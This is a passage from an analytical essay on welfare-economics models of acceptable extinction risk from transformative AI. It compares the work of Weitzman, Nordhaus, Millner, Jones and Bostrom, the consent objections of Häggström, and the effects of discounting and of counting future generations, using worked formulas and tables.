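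In Weitzman's example, γ is 2, λ is 1,000 and the probability of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5 percent. People would then give up 83 percent of their consumption to remove the risk. They would give up 33 percent if λ were 100, and 2.9 percent if λ were 6, the number Jones uses for v.

The gap between 100 and 6 comes mostly from the units. Weitzman compared the value of a whole remaining life with one year's consumption, a ratio that would be 250 on the American figures behind v = 6. Jones compared the value of one year of life with one year's consumption. Jones's comparison is the consistent one for a choice between permanent living standards, because each year of poverty should be weighed against one year of lost life. With that comparison, a floor as low as 1 percent needs a separate argument that civilisation is worth far more than the lives of the people in it.

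Weitzman was writing about climate change but thought the theorem might also apply to biotechnology, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He asked whether taking such a strong precautionary principle literally would freeze all progress, and admitted that he did not know how much extra caution it warranted. In a later exchange, he wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities (Weitzman 2011).

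### Nordhaus's and Millner's responses

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist known for his models of climate policy, argued in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His earlier draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), identifies two conditions. Utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of very low consumption must shrink slowly enough.

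Nordhaus tested the first condition with a hypothetical asteroid. Suppose deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, and it has a tiny chance of hitting the Earth and reducing consumption to zero. With γ above 1, society should pay the $10 trillion whether that chance is one in ten billion or 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thought that real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

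For the second condition, Nordhaus looked at economic history. Suppose the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of today's level shrinks in proportion to c^a, where a small a means a fat tail. Expected utility is then finite if γ is below a + 1. Nordhaus collected data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of ten-year periods and by more than half in 1.1 percent. He estimated a at about 4.2 for the disasters as a group. Even if a were 3, he calculated, the theorem would apply only if γ were at least 4, which he thought was higher than people normally show.

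The evidence is weaker for the largest falls, which matter most. For falls of more than 70 percent, his estimate of a was 2.4, with a wide margin of error, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. An a of 2.4 would lower the threshold for γ to 3.4, not far above values that economists use. National disasters from which countries recovered also provide little evidence about events that nobody would survive.

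*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner 2013) examined this and other criticisms and accepted only the objection to the utility function. Some critics had pointed out that an infinite value for the first unit of consumption saved does not oblige society to save everything. Each unit saved makes the worst future less poor and so lowers the value of saving the next, which makes the best amount to save finite. Millner replied that this argument requires a way to deliver consumption to the future with certainty. If a policy can only change the odds of a catastrophe, the total sacrifice may also be infinite. In his example, which uses a standard formula for climate damage and a theoretical distribution of warming, this happens whenever γ exceeds 1.5, provided that cutting emissions leaves the tail of the distribution equally fat. Extinction is closer to the case where a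 policy can only change the odds, because nobody would be left to use the savings.

Other critics argued that physics limits how much the Earth can warm by any given date, so the distribution of temperatures cannot have a fat tail. Millner agreed that this might be true but noted that a limit on temperature does not limit losses. The standard damage formulas leave some consumption at any finite temperature, even one at which human blood would boil. But if consumption falls to zero at a temperature the Earth might reach, any chance of reaching it makes expected utility infinitely bad when γ is 1 or more, even without a fat tail. The same is true of a technology that may kill everyone, if death counts as zero consumption.

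Millner concluded that the main question the theorem raises is how a society should value catastrophes. He warned that adding up individual preferences may not answer it. Even if no individual regards any outcome as infinitely bad, the social total can be infinite, because the most risk-averse people can dominate it however few they are.

### Lost consumption and lost lives

People who die lose their lives, which is different from living with no income, because the dead neither consume anything nor need to. According to Jones, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck have studied how the VSL can be used to value avoiding catastrophes, and their work builds on the same earlier research into valuing lives as his own. Their 2020 article is titled *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes: Lost Consumption and Lost Lives*.

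The distinction matters even for small disasters. With v = 6, a disaster that kills 1 percent of people does about six times as much harm as one that destroys 1 percent of everyone's consumption, whatever γ is. For large disasters, the comparison also depends on γ. Halving everyone's consumption is as bad as killing 12 percent of the population at γ = 1, 17 percent at γ = 2 and 25 percent at γ = 3.

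At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so a 90 percent fall in everyone's consumption lowers utility from 6 to −3, while extinction lowers it only to 0. A planner who uses this function would therefore prefer extinction to a world in which everyone survives on a tenth of American consumption, though a great many people live on that little now.

### The income at which life is worth no more than death

For any γ above 1, we can find the consumption at which the planner is indifferent between life and death by setting utility to zero. This gives c^(1−γ) = (γ − 1) × ū. Since (γ − 1) × ū equals 1 + (γ − 1)v, the zero point is

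c = [1 + (γ − 1)v]^(−1/(γ−1)).

At γ = 1, utility is 6 + log c, and the zero point is e^(−6), or 0.25 percent of average American consumption. The dollar figures below use the average of about $40,000 from which Jones derived v = 6. The last column gives the consumption at which v falls to one, which is probably its lowest plausible value.

| γ | Utility is zero at (share of US average) | In dollars a year | v falls to one at |
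|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | $100 | $270 |
| 2 | 14% | $5,700 | $11,400 |
| 3 | 28% | $11,100 | $19,200 |

The formula for the zero point is the one Weitzman used for his floor, with v in place of λ, so treating extinction as zero utility is closely related to treating it as a fall in consumption. If death has zero utility and v is 6, extinction is exactly as bad as a permanent fall in consumption to 14 percent of today's level at γ = 2, or to 28 percent at γ = 3. Putting these floors into δ* = f^(γ−1) gives 14.3 and 7.7 percent, the cutoffs for infinite consumption in the first table.

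γ matters much less in the last row of that table than in the rows above because the floor in that row rises with γ. With a fixed floor of 1 percent, raising γ from 2 to 3 cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of 100. With v fixed at 6, the same increase raises the floor from 14 to 28 percent, and the acceptable risk falls by less than half.

A planner can ignore the zero point only if everyone considered is well above it, as people with average American consumption are. Extinction would also kill the poor. In a world where half the people consume $40,000 a year and half consume $4,000, their utilities at γ = 2 are 6 and −3, an average of 1.5. Infinite consumption for everyone would raise the average to 7, so the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 79 percent to get it. At γ = 3 the poorer half's utility is −43.5 and the average is −18.75, so the planner would prefer extinction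 to leaving the world as it is.

A high γ thus makes the planner reckless when many people are poor, though it made the planner cautious when everyone was rich. The conclusion about poor people comes from fitting a curve to Americans' willingness to pay for safety and extending it to incomes a tenth as large, not from studying poor people's lives. Poor people work hard to keep themselves and their children alive, which is strong evidence that they value their lives. The curve is therefore probably wrong at low incomes, though it may still describe people near the American average fairly well.

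### Possible repairs

One solution is to raise ū until even very poor lives have positive utility. To bring the zero point down to $1,000 a year at γ = 2, ū would have to be 40 and v 39. By the method that gave $250,000 for a year of an American's life, each year would then be worth about $1.6 million and the VSL would be about $62 million, roughly six times what Americans' choices imply. The cutoff for infinite consumption would fall from 14.3 percent to 2.5 percent. A planner therefore cannot combine a constant γ of 2 and a v of 6 with the view that life on $1,000 a year is worth living.

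Another solution is to fit the function separately in each country, using what people there pay for safety. If people who consume $4,000 a year also value a year of life at six times their consumption, they too would accept a risk of up to 14.3 percent for infinite consumption at γ = 2. If they value it at only twice their consumption, their cutoff would be 33 percent, and their lives would still have positive utility.

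Problems arise when a planner adds the countries together. At γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone on $4,000 as to someone on $40,000. If v is 6 in both places, a year of the poorer person's life has a utility of 60, compared with 6 for the richer person. A planner who wants both lives to count equally has to rescale one of the utility functions, but then the extra dollar is worth only ten times as much to the poorer person. Local values of life are therefore better for finding which risks each population would accept than for calculating one cutoff for humanity.

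The third repair is to let γ vary with consumption. Millner recommended a broader family of utility functions, known as HARA (harmonic absolute risk aversion), which can keep utility finite at zero consumption. A simple member of the family is

u(c) = c / (c + 0.2),

with c again measured in units of average American consumption. Its curvature is about 0.7 for someone on a tenth of the American average and 1.7 at the average, and it approaches 2 for the very rich. Utility is zero only at zero consumption, so every living person's life is worth living. The value of a year of life is v(c) = 1 + 5c, which equals 6 at the American average, as it should, and never falls below one.

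For the average American this change makes little difference. The cutoff for a doubling of consumption rises from 7.7 percent, at a constant γ of 2, to 8.3 percent, and the cutoff for infinite consumption rises from 14.3 to 16.7 percent. In the world with two income groups, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 79 to 42 percent. That is still high because the poorer half has so much to gain. Considered on their own, people who consume $4,000 a year would accept a risk of up to 67 percent.

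## Calculations in which the benefit is longer life

A technology that makes everyone rich might also cure diseases and slow ageing. Jones added this possibility to his model of a one-time extinction risk by assuming that successful AI would halve mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The cutoffs for acceptable risk rose most steeply for the planners who had been most cautious.

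| γ | δ* for 10 percent growth, mortality unchanged | δ* for 10 percent growth, mortality halved | δ* for a singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

A planner with γ = 3 would not accept a 3 percent risk of extinction for infinite consumption, but would accept a risk of more than 26 percent if the technology doubled how long people live.

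### Why curvature matters less

When γ = 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c. The effective discount rate was 2 percent, half of it from mortality, so halving mortality lowers it to 1.5 percent. The constant 7 is then worth 7/0.015, or 466.7 units, and subtracting 1/(0.015 + 0.10), or 8.7, for the 1/c term leaves 458. Welfare without AI is still 325, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent. Higher consumption alone could not have raised welfare above 350 because yearly utility cannot exceed 7, but longer lives can because they add more years of utility.

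The effect is clearest if AI lengthens lives and does nothing else. Let consumption stay at c forever. Welfare is then u(c)/0.02 without AI and u(c)/0.015 with it, and the cutoff is

δ* = 1 − 0.015/0.02 = 25 percent.

The utility of a year of life, u(c), cancels out, so the acceptable probability of extinction is 25 percent at every γ and for every value of a year of life. This happens because extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, so the loss and the gain are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". In his table, γ affects only the amount that extra consumption adds to this 25 percent, which is large near γ = 1 and very small at γ = 3.

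A much smaller fall in mortality, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, would add 11 years to life expectancy. The planner would accept up to a 5 percent risk of extinction for this gain, even with no extra consumption. At γ = 2, the planner would accept about the same risk for a fivefold increase in the growth rate.

For the 29 percent cutoff, Jones assumed that mortality without AI would stay at 1 percent forever. If ordinary medicine would have lowered it to 0.75 percent anyway, the cutoff at γ = 2 would drop to 18.5 percent. Jones also assumed that the planner discounts the future. If later years counted in full, a doubling of life expectancy would justify a 50 percent risk. At low discount rates, the effect of mortality gains depends heavily on how the planner treats future generations.

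Jones's 29 percent cutoff, like his others, depends on his assumption that a risk of extinction is no worse than an equal risk of ordinary death. His planner would therefore see no loss in a technology that carried an annual extinction risk of 0.5 percent and lowered mortality by the same amount.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treated longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Earlier work by Bostrom, a philosopher best known for his warnings about existential risk, gave great weight to people who might live in the distant future. In this paper he considered only people who already exist (a person-affecting view). He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejected the comparison to Russian roulette because a person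 who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

His starting point is that the average person has about 40 years left. (Global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73, and the median age is a little over 30.) If superintelligence succeeds, he supposed, medicine could hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. A person whose yearly chance of dying is always m can expect to live another 1/m years, which here is about 1,400. Launching superintelligence at once, instead of never, therefore raises life expectancy if

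(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if δ is below 97 percent. Bostrom's general formula includes the quality of life before and after the launch, q₀ and q₁, and the mortality rates before and after, m₀ and m₁:

δ* = 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

This is the familiar cutoff rule, with quality-adjusted life-years in place of welfare.

| Quality of a year after success, relative to now | δ* if 40 years become 1,400 | δ* if 40 years become 60 |
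|---|---|---|
| The same | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The assumptions in the lower rows need more justification than the one in the top row. Under Jones's utility function with γ = 2, infinite consumption would raise the utility of a year of an American's life only from 6 to 7, a factor of 1.17. For a year to be two or ten times as good, most of the improvement would have to come from health or other things that money does not buy today, unless the ceiling on utility is much higher than Jones's figures imply. With a factor of 1.17, the acceptable probability of extinction in the 60-year case is 43 percent.

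Bostrom's cutoffs are for the probability that everyone dies. He noted that people might accept an even higher probability of *misaligned* superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, because such a system might not kill everyone.

### Discounting and the value of very distant years

The cutoff is 97 percent if a year of life in the thirtieth century is worth as much as next year. Bostrom also considered people who value later years less simply because they are later, with discount rates ρ of 1.5, 3 and 5 percent a year. The formula then uses m + ρ in place of the annual mortality m, so at 3 percent, 40 years are worth 18 discounted years and 1,400 years are worth only 33. The cutoff falls to 61 percent at a discount rate of 1.5 percent, 44 percent at 3 percent and 32 percent at 5 percent.

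People may also value extra years less as their lives get longer, even without discounting. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, as Bostrom pointed out. This is curvature over length of life, which is separate from the γ that describes consumption. If the value of L more years is L raised to a power a, the cutoff becomes

δ* = 1 − (L₀ / L₁)^a,

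where L₀ and L₁ are the years left without and with the technology. At a = 1, all years count equally. At a = 0.5, which is square-root utility, a life 35 times as long is only √35, or 5.9, times as valuable, and the cutoff falls from 97 to 83 percent. Estimates from health economics usually put a between 0.65 and 0.85, according to Bostrom. He took 0.74 as his central value, which by itself would lower the cutoff only to 93 percent.

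When his central assumptions are applied one after another to the choice between launching now and never launching, the cutoffs change as follows.

| Assumptions | δ* if 40 years become 1,400 | δ* if 40 years become 60 |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 33% |
| 3 percent discounting added | 44% | 15% |
| Quality of life also doubles | 72% | 58% |
| Value of extra years also diminishes (a = 0.74) | 61% | 47% |

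Discounting makes far more difference than the curvature of the utility function at the values Bostrom chose. He also tried an exponential utility function, which makes people more cautious as the stakes grow, and found broadly similar results.

A person might be much more cautious than the health-economics estimates imply. Someone who would accept at most a 10 percent risk of immediate death to double her remaining life has an a of about 0.15. Under the same formula, she would accept a 42 percent risk for 1,400 years, because a power of L has no upper limit and a long enough life will outweigh any risk short of certainty. No one has lived even 200 years, so this part of the curve is as much an extrapolation as the utility of a millionfold rise in consumption.

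### When waiting makes the technology safer

The choice between now and never leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to launch later, after more work on safety. Bostrom devoted most of his paper to it. He supposed that the risk starts at p₀ and that safety research removes a fixed proportion of it each year, equivalent to a continuous rate r, so the risk after t years is p₀ × e^(−rt). Meanwhile people keep dying at the rate m₀, and those who die before the launch miss the benefit. Expected life-years are greatest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

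p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

or immediately if it is already below that level. Above p*, another year of research saves more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths costs. The table combines this formula with the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
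|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1 percent | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The 97 percent cutoff therefore holds only if waiting does not reduce the risk. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the same person, still hoping to live 1,400 years, should not launch while the risk is above 19 percent.

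If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk approaches 100 percent as the quality of life after success grows without limit. If people can wait while safety improves, the risk at which it is best to launch approaches only 34 percent, assuming 3 percent discounting and 10 percent yearly safety progress. A larger benefit makes people more eager to reach it, but also more careful not to lose it through haste.

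A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best delay. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, raising the rate from zero to 5 percent lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 12.5 years, because most of the benefit lies in distant years. If life after success is also twice as good, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life soon. Under all of Bostrom's central assumptions, the best delay is 8.4 years and the risk at launch is about 21 percent.

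Delays can be very long when the risk is high and falls very slowly. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 0.1 percent of its current level each year, someone who discounts at 3 percent and expects no improvement in quality of life should wait 142 years. Almost everyone now alive would be dead by then.

Bostrom then allowed the rate of progress to vary, expecting safety research to go fastest after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the actual system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5 percent of the risk each year until then. Once AGI arrives, the yearly rate rises to 70 percent for about four months, drops to 25 percent for the next year, and then falls further. If an immediate launch would have carried a 20 percent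 risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is 9 months. The best pause is 1.3 years for a 50 percent risk and 5 years for a 95 percent risk.

If society could also speed up the arrival of AGI in this scenario, it should do so at initial risks of 20 or 50 percent. It would skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom summed up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the assumed burst of rapid progress. If studying a finished system were no more productive than studying its predecessors, there would be much less reason to hurry to build one.

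He also modelled tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. These tests help only if decision-makers act on the results. In the same scenario, but with developers starting with no idea whether the risk is 1 percent or 99 percent, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In some other scenarios testing shortens the pause, because a run of passes justifies an earlier launch.

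All these figures are based on the assumption that a single decision-maker can set the launch date. Bostrom warned that real attempts to pause might come too early, shift the work to less scrupulous developers or become a permanent ban. He also feared a sudden and more dangerous leap after a pause, because computing hardware would have kept improving during it. He put no probabilities on these outcomes and said that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy.

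### Differences between the old and the young

People's remaining life expectancies vary widely around the average of 40 years. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as before, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 10 years to live should want to launch once the risk falls to 48 percent, while someone with 60 years to live should want to wait until it falls to 13 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the older person would wait four months and the younger one nearly 13 years.

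Bostrom argued that giving priority to the worse off, which philosophers call prioritarianism, would usually favour an earlier launch, because the sick, the old and the poor have less to lose and many of them cannot wait. He gave no numerical weights, and his conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. Giving extra weight to people with few years left favours the old and makes the best date earlier, while giving it to people who have lived only a short time so far favours the young and makes the date later. Bostrom rejected the second measure with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he wrote that it seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it.

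The view least favorable to Bostrom's conclusion is the one he calls the "full cup", which holds that life beyond about 70 adds little. On this view, a 30-year-old who expects to reach 70 would gain almost nothing from a longer life, so only a better life could justify any risk. Bostrom replied that extra years in old age seem unattractive now because they so often bring illness and loneliness, which the technology is supposed to remove. He also cited a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, though it concerns months of life rather than centuries.

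### Whether the extra years would arrive

Bostrom called 1,400 years a conservative figure because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections that kill young adults. But the figure is conservative only if rejuvenation works, and his formula assumes that every launch that doesn't kill everyone delivers rejuvenation immediately. His 60-year case covers a modest success, but neither case covers a launch that people survive without living longer than before.

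Suppose that a successful launch has only a 5 percent chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise changes nothing. Expected remaining life is then 108 years, and the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is still 63 percent. Even a 1 percent chance would justify a 25 percent risk. With 3 percent discounting, the 5 and 1 percent chances justify risks of 3.8 and 0.8 percent. Doubts about whether the benefit will arrive are therefore decisive at 3 percent discounting but hardly matter without it, because the undiscounted benefit is so large.

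Delay has a similar effect. Bostrom expected medical advances from systems just short of AGI to take time, because treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. If the same obstacles delayed rejuvenation for 20 years after a launch, the cutoff would fall only from 97 to 95 percent without discounting, but from 44 to 21 percent with it.

Longer life might also come without superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers this possibility, although one critic in the online discussion complained that its conclusion follows trivially once the reader grants that only AI could provide immortality. In a scenario where AGI already exists and carries an 80 percent risk, the best pause is 6.3 years at present mortality, 18 years if other medicine has already reduced mortality to 0.07 percent, and 34 years if the discount rate is also 1.5 percent instead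 of 3. Even the prospect of such medicine would justify waiting, since people could expect to be alive later. Bostrom did not estimate how likely such medicine is, which anyone using his model to make a decision would need to know.

### People who do not yet exist, and what living people want

The same critic objected more strongly to leaving out future people. He argued that under a rule that considers only the living, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The figures above support his argument if years of life are not discounted, since a 1 percent chance of immortality would then justify a one-in-four risk of extinction.

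Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one component of a more plausible view, like a party in a parliament, and thinks it is useful to work out what each component implies. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive lives out their life happily.

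That reply is correct, and the calculation can allow for it without counting any future person's welfare. Suppose living people value humanity's survival as much as K extra years of their own lives. They keep this benefit both without the technology and if it succeeds, and they lose it only in extinction, so

δ* = (1,400 − 40) / (1,400 + K).

If people care about humanity's survival as much as about their own remaining 40 years, the cutoff falls from 97 to 94 percent. With 3 percent discounting, the same concern lowers it from 44 to 28 percent. To bring the discounted cutoff down to 10 percent, they would have to care roughly six times as much about humanity's survival as about the rest of their own lives.

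Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in the same discussion. He wrote that ordinary people want their children to be happy, the world not to end and their surroundings to remain understandable, and that a count of life-years captures none of this. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and that AI might make the world easier to understand. The wish that the world not end is the most important of these preferences, because only it bears directly on extinction, but Bostrom left it to a separate analysis that he has not published.

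Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubted that people would recognise the trade. He imagined asking them what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years. He predicted that most would find the question bizarre and would not answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. He offered no survey, and a bewildered answer to a strange question is weak evidence of what someone wants. But a defender who replies that people are confused about their own preferences has to explain why a formula describes those preferences better than they do, and Häggström calls that reply a form of paternalism.

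### Consent

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had argued in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, that gambling with everyone's life requires consent, just as a surgeon needs the patient's permission however favourable the odds. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He found it shockingly elitist that Bostrom said nothing about consent.

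Bostrom had already answered a version of this point from Kulveit, who complained that the surgery analogy gave the patient no say. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does make the final decision, but an analysis of the odds can help her make it, and one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to choose. He also expected the processes that actually decide the matter to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he saw the practical question as how people might nudge them.

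His distinction is sound, but it limits what a cutoff can show. A patient who chooses surgery risks only her own life, whereas launching a dangerous technology also risks the lives of people who refused. An average cutoff of 61 percent, or of 19 percent with the option of waiting, doesn't show that most people would agree to a risk just below it, because the average combines people who would gain from an early launch with people who would lose. A majority vote would not fully resolve this conflict. On the figures for the old and the young, a vote to launch at a risk of 30 percent would expose people with 60 years to live to more than twice the highest risk they would accept.

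## How much weight future generations receive

In Jones's first model, the number of future people does not affect how much extinction risk is acceptable, even if the population grows steadily, because population and the discount rate cancel out. This is true even though extinction would prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later, perhaps for millions of years, which would seem to give a planner who cares about those people a strong reason to accept less risk.

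They cancel because success in this model improves every future life in the same proportion. Suppose success permanently raises the utility of a year of life from 6 to 7, as infinite consumption would at γ = 2 if consumption would otherwise have stayed constant. If humanity has a million years left instead of a century, the welfare lost to extinction and the welfare gained from success are both ten thousand times as large, so the cutoff is 1/7, or 14.3 percent, in either case.

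### Gains that would have come anyway

Now suppose that ordinary growth would have raised utility from 6 to 7 after ten years. In that case, the technology adds one unit a year for only the first ten years. The total gain is 10 units however long humanity lasts, but the loss from extinction grows with every further year. Over a million years, the world with the technology is worth 7 million units, so the cutoff is 10/7,000,000, or about one in 700,000.

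| Length of humanity's future | δ* if the gain lasts for ever | δ* if ordinary growth catches up after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 years | 14.3% | 0.14% |
| 1 million years | 14.3% | 0.00014% |

Jones's model of a one-time risk gives results like those in the last column. At γ = 2, utility under ordinary growth is 7 − 1/c, so 1/c is the gap between utility and its ceiling of 7. With growth of 2 percent a year, the undiscounted total of that gap over all future time is 1/0.02, or 50 units. An immediate jump to infinite consumption would therefore add at most 50 units, about as much as seven extra years of life at the ceiling. With a million-year future at stake, that gain justifies an extinction risk of 0.0007 percent.

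Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so if growth of 10 percent could continue for ever, the cutoff at γ = 1 would *rise* towards 80 percent as the discount rate fell to zero. But growth can't continue for ever. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, calculated in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that even 2.1 percent a year would take income per person above $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. Suppose instead that consumption stops growing at a million times today's level. An economy growing at 10 percent reaches that level in 138 years, and one growing at 2 percent in 691. Over a million years, reaching it sooner justifies a risk of about 0.02 percent, so a planner with logarithmic utility would also be very cautious.

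In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), the philosopher Toby Ord showed that bringing progress forward may have no value, depending on what eventually ends humanity. If the end comes on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, moving everything ten years ahead replaces ten years at today's quality of life with ten more at the final quality. In the example above, that is the gain of 10 units. But if humanity ends when it discovers some fatal invention, faster progress also brings the end forward by ten years. People lose ten years at a utility of 6 and gain nothing, so the planner should refuse the technology even if it carries no immediate risk. Ord did not try to decide which kind of ending is more likely.

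Bostrom had compared speed with safety in his 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*. Other galaxies could support an enormous number of people, he argued, so every year of delay in settling them is a huge loss. But galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years. He concluded that, from a utilitarian standpoint, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a technology that brought settlement forward by ten years would justify a risk of at most about one in 100 million. The article's title refers to the loss from delay, although people now often use it for the loss from extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Astronomical waste*.

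### Discounting and population growth

These tiny cutoffs depend on counting distant years in full. Jones's baseline gives them very little weight. If the population is constant, his figures imply a ρ of 2 percent. At that rate, a year of life 500 years from now counts about 1/22,000 as much as a year of life today.

One justification for discounting is pure time preference, the view that welfare matters less simply because it comes later. Many philosophers reject this, since a person's date of birth seems irrelevant to how much her life matters. Another justification is that later people may never exist. But this alone would justify a rate of 2 percent a year only if the chance of extinction were 86 percent a century. That is far higher than even Ord's alarming estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100.

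Jones therefore repeated his singularity calculation after lowering ρ − b, the discount rate minus the birth rate, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. With mortality at 1 percent, the effective discount rate falls from 2 to 0.55 percent. If AI also halves mortality, the rate in the world with AI falls to 0.05 percent.

| γ | δ*, baseline, mortality unchanged | δ*, baseline, mortality halved | δ*, less discounting, mortality unchanged | δ*, less discounting, mortality halved |
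|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

At γ = 2, giving more weight to the future cuts the highest acceptable extinction risk by more than half if AI only raises consumption, but triples it if AI also lengthens life. Without AI, welfare at the lower discount rate is 7/0.0055 − 1/0.0255, or 1,234 units. Infinite consumption raises it to 7/0.0055, or 1,273 units, a gain of 3.1 percent of the new total. If AI also halves mortality, welfare rises to 7/0.0005, or 14,000 units. Most of that total is a gain over welfare without AI, so a much higher risk is acceptable.

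The 14,000 units come mainly from extra people. Jones held the birth rate constant as a share of the population, so halving mortality permanently raises annual population growth by half a percentage point. After 1,000 years there are about 150 times as many people as there would have been without AI, and 61 percent of the welfare in the successful world comes after that date. The cutoff is also sensitive to the exact value of ρ − b. It would be 52 percent if ρ − b were zero, and would approach 100 percent as ρ − b fell toward −0.5 percent.

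Jones responded to this objection with a case that has no discounting, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and consumption doesn't change. If everyone lives twice as long, the population eventually doubles and then stays constant. Total welfare also doubles, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Jones took this to show that the constant birth rate is not important. The case shows that longer lives can justify large risks without endless population growth, but the cutoff is far below 91 percent, and the population still doubles.

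If people lived for 200 years instead of 100 but had children half as often, the population would be older but stay the same size. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would see no gain from the longer lives and would accept no risk to achieve them.

| What happens to births when lifespans double | δ* for longer life alone |
|---|---|
| The birth rate stays the same and the population grows for ever | 91% |
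| The number of births stays the same and the population doubles | 50% |
| Births halve and the population stays the same | 0 |

The first row uses Jones's lower discounting, and the others use none. If ordinary medicine would have doubled lifespans 200 years later anyway, the acceptable extinction risk of 50 percent would fall to 0.01 percent for a million-year future.

### Counting everyone or only the living

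Jones's planner holds a discounted version of the total view, on which the welfare of everyone who ever lives counts, including people who exist only because of the planner's choice. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist now or will exist whatever the planner chooses count. Every future person's existence depends on humanity surviving, so a planner with a person-affecting view would consider only the living in this gamble.

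Suppose both planners face the same gamble, with γ = 2 and birth and death rates of 1 percent. Consumption becomes infinite if the technology works and grows at the ordinary 2 percent a year if nobody uses it. The number of people now alive falls by 1 percent a year as they die, so their effective discount rate is ρ + 1 percent. At ρ = 2 percent, their welfare is 7/0.03 − 1/0.05 = 213 units without the technology and 233 if it works, so the cutoff is 8.6 percent.

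| Who counts | Discount rate ρ | δ* for infinite consumption | δ* if mortality also halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living | 2% | 8.6% | 24% |
| Everyone | 2% | 7.1% | 30% |
| The living | 0 | 4.8% | 52% |
| Everyone, for a million years | 0 | 0.0007% | 0.0007% to almost 100%, depending on births |

With Jones's discounting, counting future people hardly changes the acceptable risk of extinction, because people already alive receive about two-thirds of the welfare his planner counts in the world without AI. Without discounting, the highest acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption is thousands of times lower if future people count.

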